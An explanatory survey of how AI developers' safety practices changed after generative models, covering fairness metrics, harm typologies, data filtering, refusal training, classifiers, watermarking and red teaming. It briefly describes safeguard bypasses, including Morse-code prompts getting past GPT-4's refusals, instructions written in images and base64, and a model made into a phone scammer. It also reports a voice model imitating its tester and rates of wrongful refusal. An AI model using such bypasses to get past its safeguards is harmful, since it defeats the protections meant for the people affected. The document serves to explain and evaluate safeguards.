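# How AI developers' safety practices changed after generative AI: harms covered and organisational priorities

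## Responsible AI before generative models, and what open-ended output changed

Responsible AI is a company's organised work to find and reduce the harms its AI systems cause, under principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability. The field took shape around systems that classify, score or recommend, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay, rank job applicants or match a face to a photograph. Generative models, which produce new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction, came later. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E appeared in 2021 and its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. These products and their competitors brought harms that teams focused on loan and hiring models had little reason to plan for, including invented facts, sexual images of real people and cloned voices.

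### A typical programme, about 2018 to 2022

Most programmes started from a published list of principles. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that had found 84 such lists. The lists agreed at a high level but left it very unclear what engineers should do differently in their daily work.

Software toolkits turned the fairness principle into measures that engineers could compute. IBM released one in 2018, and *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a package of more than 71 bias measures and nine algorithms for reducing bias. The user first specifies a favourable label, which is an outcome that benefits the recipient, such as a loan or a job, and a protected attribute that divides people into groups, such as race or gender. Some of the algorithms then alter the training data, some alter the training itself, and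 others adjust the predictions of a finished model. The package came with seven tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, income, reoffending and medical spending. Developers could add support for text and images later by writing the code for it.

Fairlearn, a similar open-source library, began at Microsoft Research. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to evaluate a model's output across affected populations. The project's guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lists several kinds of harm. Allocation harm means withholding an opportunity such as a loan or a school place, and quality-of-service harm means working less well for some people, as face recognition often did. The guide also lists stereotyping and erasure, where a system behaves as if a group did not exist. It recommends the package mainly for allocation and quality-of-service harms because they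 are the easiest to measure. The tools were therefore weakest on stereotyping and erasure, which text and image generators can produce.

Documentation was the other main tool. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that every released model carry a model card, a one- to two-page record of what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. One of the template's nine sections covers intended and out-of-scope uses. Another reports results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, since a good average can hide a bad result for darker-skinned women, for example. The proposal followed a series of such discoveries, including one by Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Both worked examples in the paper are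 narrow models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

Datasheets do the same job for the data. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) says they describe a dataset's characteristics, its purpose, and how its makers collected and processed it. The paper also reports a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

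Some companies also reviewed systems before launch and recorded whom the systems might harm, a process often called impact assessment, but this was not yet common. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, and only a few described a review process designed to anticipate problems. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said their employers acted when the press or a regulator forced them to. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found out. The researchers recruited through personal recommendation, and 21 of the 26 interviewees lived in the United States, so the proportions cannot be generalised to the industry. Still, the interviews suggest that much of the work before generative AI was done by a few people with a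 toolkit and a template, not by a large and settled programme.

### One fairness test, with numbers

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. The simplest test of fairness is demographic parity, which requires the chance of approval to be the same in every group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The two approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest approval rate minus the lowest, which here is 15 percentage points. The corresponding ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75.

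Whether a 15-point difference is too large depends on the convention used. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows common practice in treating a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, and describes that threshold as a research convention without legal force. Many analysts instead compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", which this lender would also fail. Fairlearn warns against this practice. The rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, where it originated, and even there a ratio below 0.8 is only preliminary evidence of discrimination.

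A different test can clear the same model. Suppose it later becomes possible to say which applicants would have repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among them | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among them | 6 (15%) | 9 (15%) |
| All approvals | 60 | 45 |

Equalized odds requires both percentages to match across groups, and in this table they do. The model treats good risks in group A the same as good risks in group B, and does the same for bad risks. Its approval rates differ because, in these invented figures, fewer people in group B would repay. If past injustice caused that difference in repayment, the model will carry it into its approvals while still satisfying equalized odds. Bellamy and colleagues mention a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and a proof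 that no model can satisfy all of them at once.

People disagreed about fairness long before chatbots, but the problem had fixed parts. *Responsible AI in the generative era*, a 2023 essay by Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist working with Amazon, illustrates this with a lending model. The model has two possible outputs, and the data include each applicant's group and a repayment record to check against. A lender can pick a definition of fairness, for instance that the share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejects should differ by no more than 1% between men and women. It can then train the model under that condition, and an auditor can check the result.

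### The same test for a story about a doctor

Demographic parity is difficult to apply to a model that writes stories. Kearns gives the example of a prompt in which a Dr. Hanson studies a patient's chart, and considers requiring the model to continue it with male and female pronouns about equally often. This applies demographic parity to pronouns instead of approvals. The same rule would presumably have to cover nurses, firefighters, pilots and professors. It would also give the wrong result when the context indicates gender, such as when the prompt mentions Dr. Hanson's beard or the character plays in the Women's National Basketball Association.

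Story generation has no fixed set of outputs, so researchers must choose a feature to count before they can compare rates, and the finding depends on that choice. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gender disparity of only about 2% across occupations, but disparities above 10% when the researchers looked at ethnicity. Counting characters also reveals little about how stories portray them, so balancing the pronouns would not correct differences in portrayal. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that stories by OpenAI's GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power.

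It is also unclear which group is affected. The lender turned down real applicants, whereas Dr. Hanson is fictional. If the story does harm, the harm is mostly representational, meaning that it comes from depicting a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or distorted way. Such harm affects readers and women doctors at large. The harm may instead fall on the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own product, separates fairness to the user from fairness to people whom a system ranks, and notes that statistical parity applies only where there is a classification decision. Instead of testing for parity, the study took prompts from ChatGPT users, generated answers as if the user had a different name, and had a language model judge whether the pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype.

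Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs over random English prompts. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, and highest on "write a story", according to the judging model. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2% on that task, while all the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Human raters largely agreed with the judging model about gender, but less so about race. Outsiders cannot rerun the study because the chats are private. The study does show that fairness testing continued after the move to open-ended output, though in a very different form from the testing of loan decisions.

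The hardest problem is the loss of a correct answer to measure open-ended output against. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for story openings about characters in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The paper compared these results with two benchmarks: US labour statistics, in which the median occupation was 47.3% male, and a survey of how people perceive jobs, in which the median was 56.5%. All ten models produced too few men by either measure. Yet when the occupations were ranked from most female to most male, every model's ranking was closer to the survey than to the labour statistics. The models had added women in nearly every occupation but kept the stereotyped order. A developer could reasonably aim for the workforce figures or for an even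 split, and no later event will show which target was right, whereas a lender can check a prediction of default against whether the borrower repays.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, gave 82% of its stories a male lead. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models also differ in size and training data. Eloundou and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it made biases roughly three to twelve times smaller. The two results are compatible because Eloundou and colleagues measured how answers change with the user's name, not who appears in a story.

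An adjustment that improves a generative model's response to one prompt can worsen its response to another. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the controversy of February 2024, when Google's Gemini varied race and gender in pictures of soldiers and political figures from periods when nearly all of them were men of European descent. The paper argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in all its contexts, because each combination of population, use and sensitive attribute has its own requirements. This argument rules out certifying a model as fair for every use, but the paper accepts that a model can still be tested in a particular context. Kearns recommends such testing for a generative model that a bank wants to use in lending. Where a generative model makes decisions of this kind, the fairness tests used before generative AI still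 work and still need to be run.

### Privacy, explanation and the concerns that were new

Kearns describes a similar change in privacy risks. A lending model can leak an applicant's data, for example when it predicts a default with 100% confidence because that case was in its training set. Engineers already had methods to limit how much any single record can influence the output. A generative model can also copy material in ways that are harder to detect. When asked for help with a program, it may reproduce code from its training data but rename the variables to match the user's, so a search for exact matches finds nothing. Explanation also became harder, because there is little to explain about a citation to a nonexistent paper, whereas one can try to explain why a model refused a loan.

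Besides these harder versions of old problems, Kearns lists concerns that narrow models do not raise. The best known is fabrication, usually called hallucination, in which a model makes plausible but false statements. A model asked for papers by Michael Kearns may return realistic titles with likely co-authors, none of them real, because it generates probable words and does not look anything up. Another concern is intellectual property. People may object to a generated painting of a skateboarding cat in the style of Andy Warhol, even if it copies no single Warhol, if the model learned the style from his work. Kearns also lists cheating in education and the disruption of work.

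Toxicity, meaning offensive or disturbing content, is also on his list, but the problem was only partly new. In 2018, one of the two original model cards described a model that detected toxic comments written by people. Generative models added the possibility that a company's own product would produce toxic text.

In July 2023, Amazon listed its concerns for generative AI as accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy. The list keeps the older concerns of fairness and privacy and adds newer ones. However, it does not show how many people work on each, and a company can add a concern to a list without committing resources to it.

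### Harms in text, images and audio

The medium makes a large difference to what goes wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Text systems accounted for 219, image systems for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, and 62 involved several media. For images, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the literature and sorted it into 22 types of risk. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, did comparable work on speech from 35 incidents between 2019 and 2023. Together with Kearns's list they give roughly this picture:

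| Medium | Harm in ordinary use | Deliberate misuse | Who else gets hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Invented facts and citations, offensive replies | Disinformation, fraud | Writers whose work went into training, editors facing a flood of machine-written submissions |
| Images | Stereotyped pictures from an innocent prompt | Sexual images of real people and of children, faked news pictures | The person in the picture, artists whose work went into training |
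| Audio | Systems that exclude some speakers | Impersonation, phone fraud, false emergency calls | The person whose voice someone copied, people whose homes the police raid |

A caller who uses a synthetic voice for swatting falsely reports a bomb or a violent crime, and armed police arrive at a school, a hospital or a stranger's house.

Early predictions of which harms would matter were not very reliable. In 2023 Bird and colleagues could cite papers that anticipated fraud with generated images, but none that had observed it. The following year a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which recounts the case, finds that voice-clone scams against ordinary families make up a larger share of reported incidents. Synthetic political video had caused much alarm, but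 the review found no documented case of one changing a result in the 2024 elections.

### Ordinary use, misuse and people outside the system

Google's paper on its image generator, *Imagen 3* (2024), divides content risks into intentional misuse and unintentional failure in benign use. The two need different remedies, since a more accurate model helps users who make innocent requests, while a more realistic one may simply help forgers make better forgeries. Both kinds of risk can harm people who have never used the product, for example through a forged nude or a stereotyped picture.

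Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded, and hallucination contributed to 56. Hallucination was prominent in text systems, while malicious use was the most common factor in every other medium. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found mostly non-malicious harm to the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that generative AI has changed the pattern of harm.

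Even before generative models, AI systems could harm people who had no say in their use. A rejected loan applicant, for example, did not choose the lender's model. But the lender has the applicant's file and can compare the model's results across groups. The maker of a voice-cloning tool has no file on the woman whose voice a customer uploads, and testing the model's accuracy will not protect her. Protecting her requires safeguards on what customers do with the tool, and fairness toolkits contain none.

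Incident databases are also slanted, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They record single events, and deepfakes are more newsworthy than a wrong answer that somebody corrected. Social media posts capture more of the everyday and gradual harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 posts from an 18-month period by the harm they described, and 94,005, about 16%, concerned fabrication and inaccuracy. Another 19,100 concerned addiction, dependency or over-reliance, and 8,477 described grief when a companion chatbot changed character or disappeared. Harms of that sort build up over months, so they have no single date for a database to record. However, people cannot post about harms they are unaware of, such as fake images of themselves that they have never seen.

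### What the ethics literature discussed by early 2024

Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, gives the broadest view of how the discussion had changed by then. He reviewed 179 papers, nearly all from 2021 onwards, and identified 378 issues in 19 topic areas. Earlier surveys of AI ethics guidelines had repeatedly found the same principles: transparency, fairness, security, safety, accountability, privacy and beneficence. Compared with those surveys, Hagendorff found more emphasis on fairness and safety, less on trustworthiness and accountability, and about the same on transparency and sustainability. Hallucination, harmful content, copyright, alignment and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards) were new topics. Fairness was by far the most discussed topic, ahead of safety, harmful content, hallucination and privacy.

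This appears to contradict the idea that new harms pushed fairness aside, but there are reasons for caution. Hagendorff's fairness category is wide, and includes the concentration of power in large AI laboratories, unequal access in poorer countries and the diversity of the research workforce. Little of that resembles comparing approval rates. He also excluded arguments about traditional classification or prediction, so the review could not show a decline in work on lending and hiring models. He compares a sample of research papers with a baseline of guidelines, which are different kinds of document. He also complains that much of the literature repeats earlier publications without checking their evidence, which inflates the count for topics that are already popular. Finally, the review shows what scholars wrote about in those years, and company staff may have spent their time on something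 else.

The new harms may have added to developers' older priorities or displaced them. If they added to them, developers would have hired new staff and adopted new methods, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output), while still testing lending and hiring models as before. If they displaced them, the same few people would have moved to the new problems, and developers would have cut back the older tests or stopped them. A third possibility, which is harder to detect, is that companies could have kept the word "fairness" in their documents while changing the work it described from measuring decisions about people to screening what a chatbot says. Telling these possibilities apart takes evidence of what developers tested, whom they employed and what their products did once people were using them.

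## Developers' documents: safeguards for text, images and audio

Many developers publish a system card when they release a generative product. It describes the model and its safeguards, the tests of both, and the remaining risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. The argument for system cards is that risk arises in the whole product, not only in the model, so they should cover more than a model card, which describes the model alone.

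Companies use different formats. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their leading models. Anthropic's Claude cards covered red teaming and attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Google relied mainly on model cards, with separate safety guides for developers, and Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" with similar contents. Meta had 22 system cards on how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see, and later added some for generative features. OpenAI's documents cover text, images and voice and go back to 2022, so they allow the closest comparison across media, although OpenAI's practice may not be typical.

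OpenAI's usage policies forbid political deepfakes of real people, so a user may not upload a photograph of a local politician and ask ChatGPT for a realistic picture of him in handcuffs. Some of the company's safeguards apply before any such request, when it selects training data and trains the model to decline. Others check the request and the finished picture, and the rest mark the file and monitor the account.

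### Filtering the training data

A model is less likely to produce a kind of picture that was missing from its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company therefore removed graphic violence and sexual images before training its 2022 image generator. Staff wrote a specification of the unwanted images, collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled images that the classifier had difficulty sorting, and OpenAI retrained it. The company set the filter to remove anything doubtful, because it could train the model on more images later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break any rules.

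To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material. But when asked for "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, while the unfiltered version produced more men than women. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the dataset's captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

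The company's remedy was to give extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. In its example, a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess which dataset an image came from, and set

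weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Reweighting reduced the filters' effect on "man" and "woman" to about 1% in either direction. Because it restored the original proportions rather than equalising them, the model still learned whatever bias the unfiltered data contained. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for DALL·E 3 (2023) and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

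OpenAI also selected training data to keep its model from copying images. It gave the model 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred pictures that duplicated a training image. Nearly all were simple graphics that appeared in the data many times with small changes, such as a clock face showing different hours. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI repeated the search on a new model trained on the smaller dataset and found no copies. Human raters slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

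For text, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to filter erotic material out of GPT-4's training data. By August 2024 its filters also covered hateful content, violence, CSAM (child sexual abuse material) and information useful for weapons, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). But the company concluded that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after this stage, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. In the politician's case, for example, a filter for offensive content would not remove the relevant training data, because an image model can learn to fake an arrest from ordinary photographs of faces and police officers, and a voice model can learn imitation from ordinary speech.

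### Post-training

Developers also use post-training to teach a model which requests to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from 2023, describes the steps for text. Human trainers wrote sample answers, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. The trainers then ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much trainers would like an answer, and then trained GPT-4 to produce answers that scored well. OpenAI could teach the model to refuse certain requests by telling trainers to prefer refusals for them.

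The method left GPT-4 too cautious in some places and too compliant in others, especially where the trainers' instructions had been vague. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward, a copy of GPT-4 that graded answers against a written rubric. One rubric sorted answers into refusals in the desired style, evasive refusals, disallowed content and safe replies. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also had its models rewrite harmful prompts into almost identical harmless ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell the two apart.

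OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. When given sentence openings from a public dataset to complete, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Reducing fabrication required a different method because an invented citation breaks no content rule. When GPT-4 worked from a supplied document, OpenAI had it list the unsupported statements in its answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then trained the reward model on pairs of answers from before and after this process. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding such errors. The procedure can still fail because a model checking its own answer can miss the same fabrication twice.

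Users could still get around the training. GPT-4 sometimes refused an image request in English but passed it to DALL·E 3 when the user wrote it in Morse code. Shane Jones, a software engineer, was the first to report this flaw publicly. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model has no reason to refuse an innocent request for a story but can still write a stereotyped one. This limit matters more for the older fairness work. Refusals and data filters also can't fix a model that works less well for some groups than for others.

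OpenAI's newer models aim for "safe completions", which help as far as the rules allow instead of refusing outright. For text, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests safely more often than its predecessor and refused harmless ones less often. Astra also applies stricter rules to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. For images, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares an instant mode with a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image and has learned to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. Prompts written to provoke violations succeeded 22.0% of the time in instant mode and 6.7% in thinking mode, before any blocking.

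Voice raises safety questions that text does not, such as whether a model should identify a speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still recognise famous quotations, so it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln whoever recites it. After this training, the model refused 98% of the requests it should refuse, up from 83%. It answered 83% of those it should answer, up from 70%, so it still refused about one legitimate request in six. OpenAI also trained it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to hedge when describing an accent.

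OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o worked equally well for speakers with different voices, an example of the older concern with quality-of-service harm. It compared official system voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries. GPT-4o performed slightly but not significantly worse on the varied voices, and its refusals did not vary. Most of the recordings in these tests were synthetic, so they lacked the background noise and crosstalk of real conversations.

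### From a written policy to an enforceable rule

A rubric or classifier needs a rule precise enough for software to apply, and "no inappropriate sexual content" is too vague. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI printed part of its instructions for sorting text into non-sexual, erotic and generally illegal content. The instructions are detailed enough to specify that an elf counts as a person and a unicorn counts as an animal. When GPT-4 mislabelled an example using a draft of the instructions, staff could look for the gap in the wording that had caused the mistake.

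IBM released a set of tools for this work in August 2026. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured file that a lawyer can read and a program can use. For each risk, the file lists what a reply cannot and may contain. Other fields specify the type of reply, such as an explicit refusal or transfer to a human, and a code for the application to raise if the model breaks the rule.

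One example is a tourism chatbot whose rule on alcohol depends on local law. Where adults may drink, the rule on minors and beer prohibits instructions for obtaining alcohol or getting past an age check, and calls for an explicit refusal. It permits facts about the legal drinking age and the effects of alcohol on a developing body. Where alcohol is illegal, the rule covers every user and prohibits any information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes and bar recommendations. The chatbot should politely suggest something non-alcoholic instead.

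Software then turns the file into training data. A language model reads the policy and writes questions designed to break it, and a program removes near-duplicates. Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier, keeps only the questions that are unsafe under the policy. The language model then writes replies using the permitted content, and Granite Guardian discards any that are unsafe. Developers can use the remaining pairs to train or test a model. They can instead give the policy directly to a recent version of Granite Guardian, which checks replies while the application runs.

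IBM tried the format on people who work in AI safety and regulation. Five participants discussed 102 draft policies, and a sixth, with real authority in the company, decided which to approve, leaving 80. Many of the drafts duplicated each other, and the approver rejected some because the risk did not need a rule in that setting. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups largely ignored the fields for the type of reply and the code to raise, although software needs these to act on a violation. Baracaldo and colleagues think developers can fill them in later. The work shows how a company can write such rules, but it provides little evidence of how well they work, because it had only nine participants and reports no figures for how well the trained models obeyed.

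### Checking the request and the result

Content classifiers are separate models that check requests or outputs and block or flag those that break the rules. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures during the 2022 preview. Later systems make finer distinctions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that reads each request before image generation starts and refuses it if it breaks policy. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, examines any uploaded photograph together with the instruction, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can produce a harmful edit. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

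For Images 2.0, OpenAI published how much each check contributed. It generated pictures from prompts written to provoke violations, had an automated grader judge each picture ten times, and counted what each check would have caught:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
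| Picture check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Two checks worked better than one, but their errors were related. In instant mode, 27 bad pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 if the errors had been unrelated. In thinking mode the checks missed a larger share of the bad pictures, presumably because the model's training had already dealt with the obvious cases. Because of that training, the share of attempts with a safe outcome was almost the same in both modes, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

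How much the safeguards rely on blocking also depends on the harm. In tests of one of the two Images 2.5 models, 90.4% of political prompts led to a harmless picture and the checks blocked another 9.2%. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless picture and the checks blocked 89.1%. If the checks failed, the model would therefore release far more sexual images than political ones. Across all categories, the two models showed the user a violating picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of attempts.

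OpenAI says it safeguards text by training its models to refuse some requests, running classifiers and detecting abuse afterwards. For GPT-4o's speech, it transcribed what the user and the model said and ran its text classifier on the transcript. A transcript leaves out music and the sound of a voice, so OpenAI built separate filters for those and, in an early trial, instructed the model not to sing.

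A model can imitate a person's voice without any abusive request. During testing, GPT-4o once shouted "No!" and continued in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI had restricted the model to preset voices recorded with actors and added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice while the model speaks. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages.

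A company can check a picture before showing it, but a listener hears speech as the model produces it. OpenAI's 2026 voice models listen and talk at the same time, which leaves even less time for checks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or end the conversation. IT Brief UK reports that these models also use a fixed set of voices and have safeguards against imitating real people.

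### A 95% classifier and one million requests

An accurate classifier can still make many mistakes if abuse is rare. In a hypothetical set of one million image requests, 1,000 are abusive. A classifier that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would catch 950 abusive requests and block 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Abusive | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
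| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 |

The classifier lets 50 abusive requests pass and blocks 10,940 requests, of which 9,990 are legitimate and fewer than 9% are abusive. Adding a second classifier with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would reduce the abusive requests that pass to two or three, but it would roughly double the wrongful refusals, to about 19,900. Developers therefore cannot just keep adding checks. They have to decide how many innocent requests they will refuse to stop one more abusive one, and that number ought to differ between a sexual image of a child and a rude cartoon.

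OpenAI says its users generate more than three billion images a week, according to The Next Web. If the invented rates applied to that volume, about 150,000 abusive requests would get through every week and 30 million legitimate ones would be blocked. The real rates are unknown. OpenAI measured 96.1% for Images 2.0, close to the 95% in the example, but it used deliberately difficult prompts. Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports how often legitimate requests are wrongly blocked, so an outsider cannot complete the calculation.

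### Marking what gets through

If the picture of the politician passes every check, provenance marking can still help people recognise it as synthetic. OpenAI uses C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a signed record of a file's origin as metadata, and Google DeepMind's SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark into the picture itself. The methods complement each other because a screenshot discards the metadata but may preserve the watermark.

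In April 2026, OpenAI's images carried a watermark that the company read with internal tools. With Images 2.5, it adopted SynthID, a competitor's system, for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that SynthID has also covered supported audio since 31 July 2026, and that a public tool can check audio files for OpenAI's marks. Text is harder to mark because copying a paragraph leaves the file's metadata behind, and a watermark would have to be in the choice of words, which paraphrasing changes.

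OpenAI concedes that no single method solves the problem. A picture without a mark may still be synthetic, because other generators may not add marks and people can remove or damage them. Marks also help only if somebody checks for them. A newspaper may check the picture of the politician before printing it, but members of a group chat probably will not. Proving that a nude image is fake also does not undo the humiliation of the person it depicts.

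### Watching accounts

Developers monitor usage for patterns that a single request does not reveal. With GPT-4, OpenAI combined automated detection with human reviewers, and could warn, suspend or ban users for repeated violations. By 2026, it could also restrict an account before banning it. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. During voice calls, GPT-Live's monitors can end the conversation or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it.

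Figures on enforcement are rare. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than three million images, and that OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, leading to account deactivations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million images, there would have been about 450 confirmed violations. The preview admitted only trusted users, and the count includes only images the system flagged, so it cannot be used to estimate abuse today.

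Enforcement usually comes after the harm. Suspending a user, for example, will not remove a picture of a politician that has already spread. Suspension also works only on a service that the developer runs, because someone running a downloaded model at home has no account to suspend.

### Red teaming as a procedure

Developers look for weaknesses in all these safeguards by red teaming. The fullest corporate account, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), draws on more than 80 operations that the company's red team had carried out by October 2024.

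Microsoft's testers first ask what harm a product could do where people will use it, then work backwards to ways of causing that harm. The same model needs different tests when it summarises patient records than when it is part of a creative writing tool. The testers also consider what the model can do. A large model may follow harmful instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, but a small one may not understand them, in which case testing it this way wastes effort.

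The choice of testers affects which risks they find. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts for GPT-4, in fields including fairness, chemistry, law and healthcare. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that the selection probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. For GPT-4o, it used more than 100 testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024. Ten people tested early versions and 65 tested the final candidates, starting with an internal tool and ending with the real phone app.

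Microsoft's testers record the system, the person they are imitating, the steps they took, the weakness and the resulting harm, so that someone else can reproduce the finding. In one operation, a model that reads both text and images usually refused illegal requests sent as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions across a picture. The testers attributed this to insufficient safety training, which gives the product team a place to start. In another operation, they connected a language model to speech software and got it to act as an automated telephone scammer.

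At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. OpenAI turns findings into repeatable tests and sometimes into training data. Retesting then shows whether the fixes worked. For GPT-Live, testers began with a version that had no safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. The first round led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the model already complied with its policy on voice cloning. OpenAI states that the later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust, but gives no numbers for those rounds.

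Microsoft says it formed its red team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and for ways of fooling classifiers. The team continued security testing after generative products arrived, but these products also led it to test more and more for harmful content, with open-source software to help handle the volume. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this content "responsible AI harms". Their examples are hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material, and do not include unequal approval rates for loans. Other teams at Microsoft may still measure those rates, but the red team now uses "responsible AI" mainly to refer to the content a model produces.

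Red teaming can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found no agreed definition of the term. They accept that red teaming can be valuable inside a company, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". The developers' documents partly support their view. The term covers both ten people trying an unfinished model and 65 people using a phone app, so a reader who sees only the term cannot tell which took place.

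### When a correction caused the error: Gemini in February 2024

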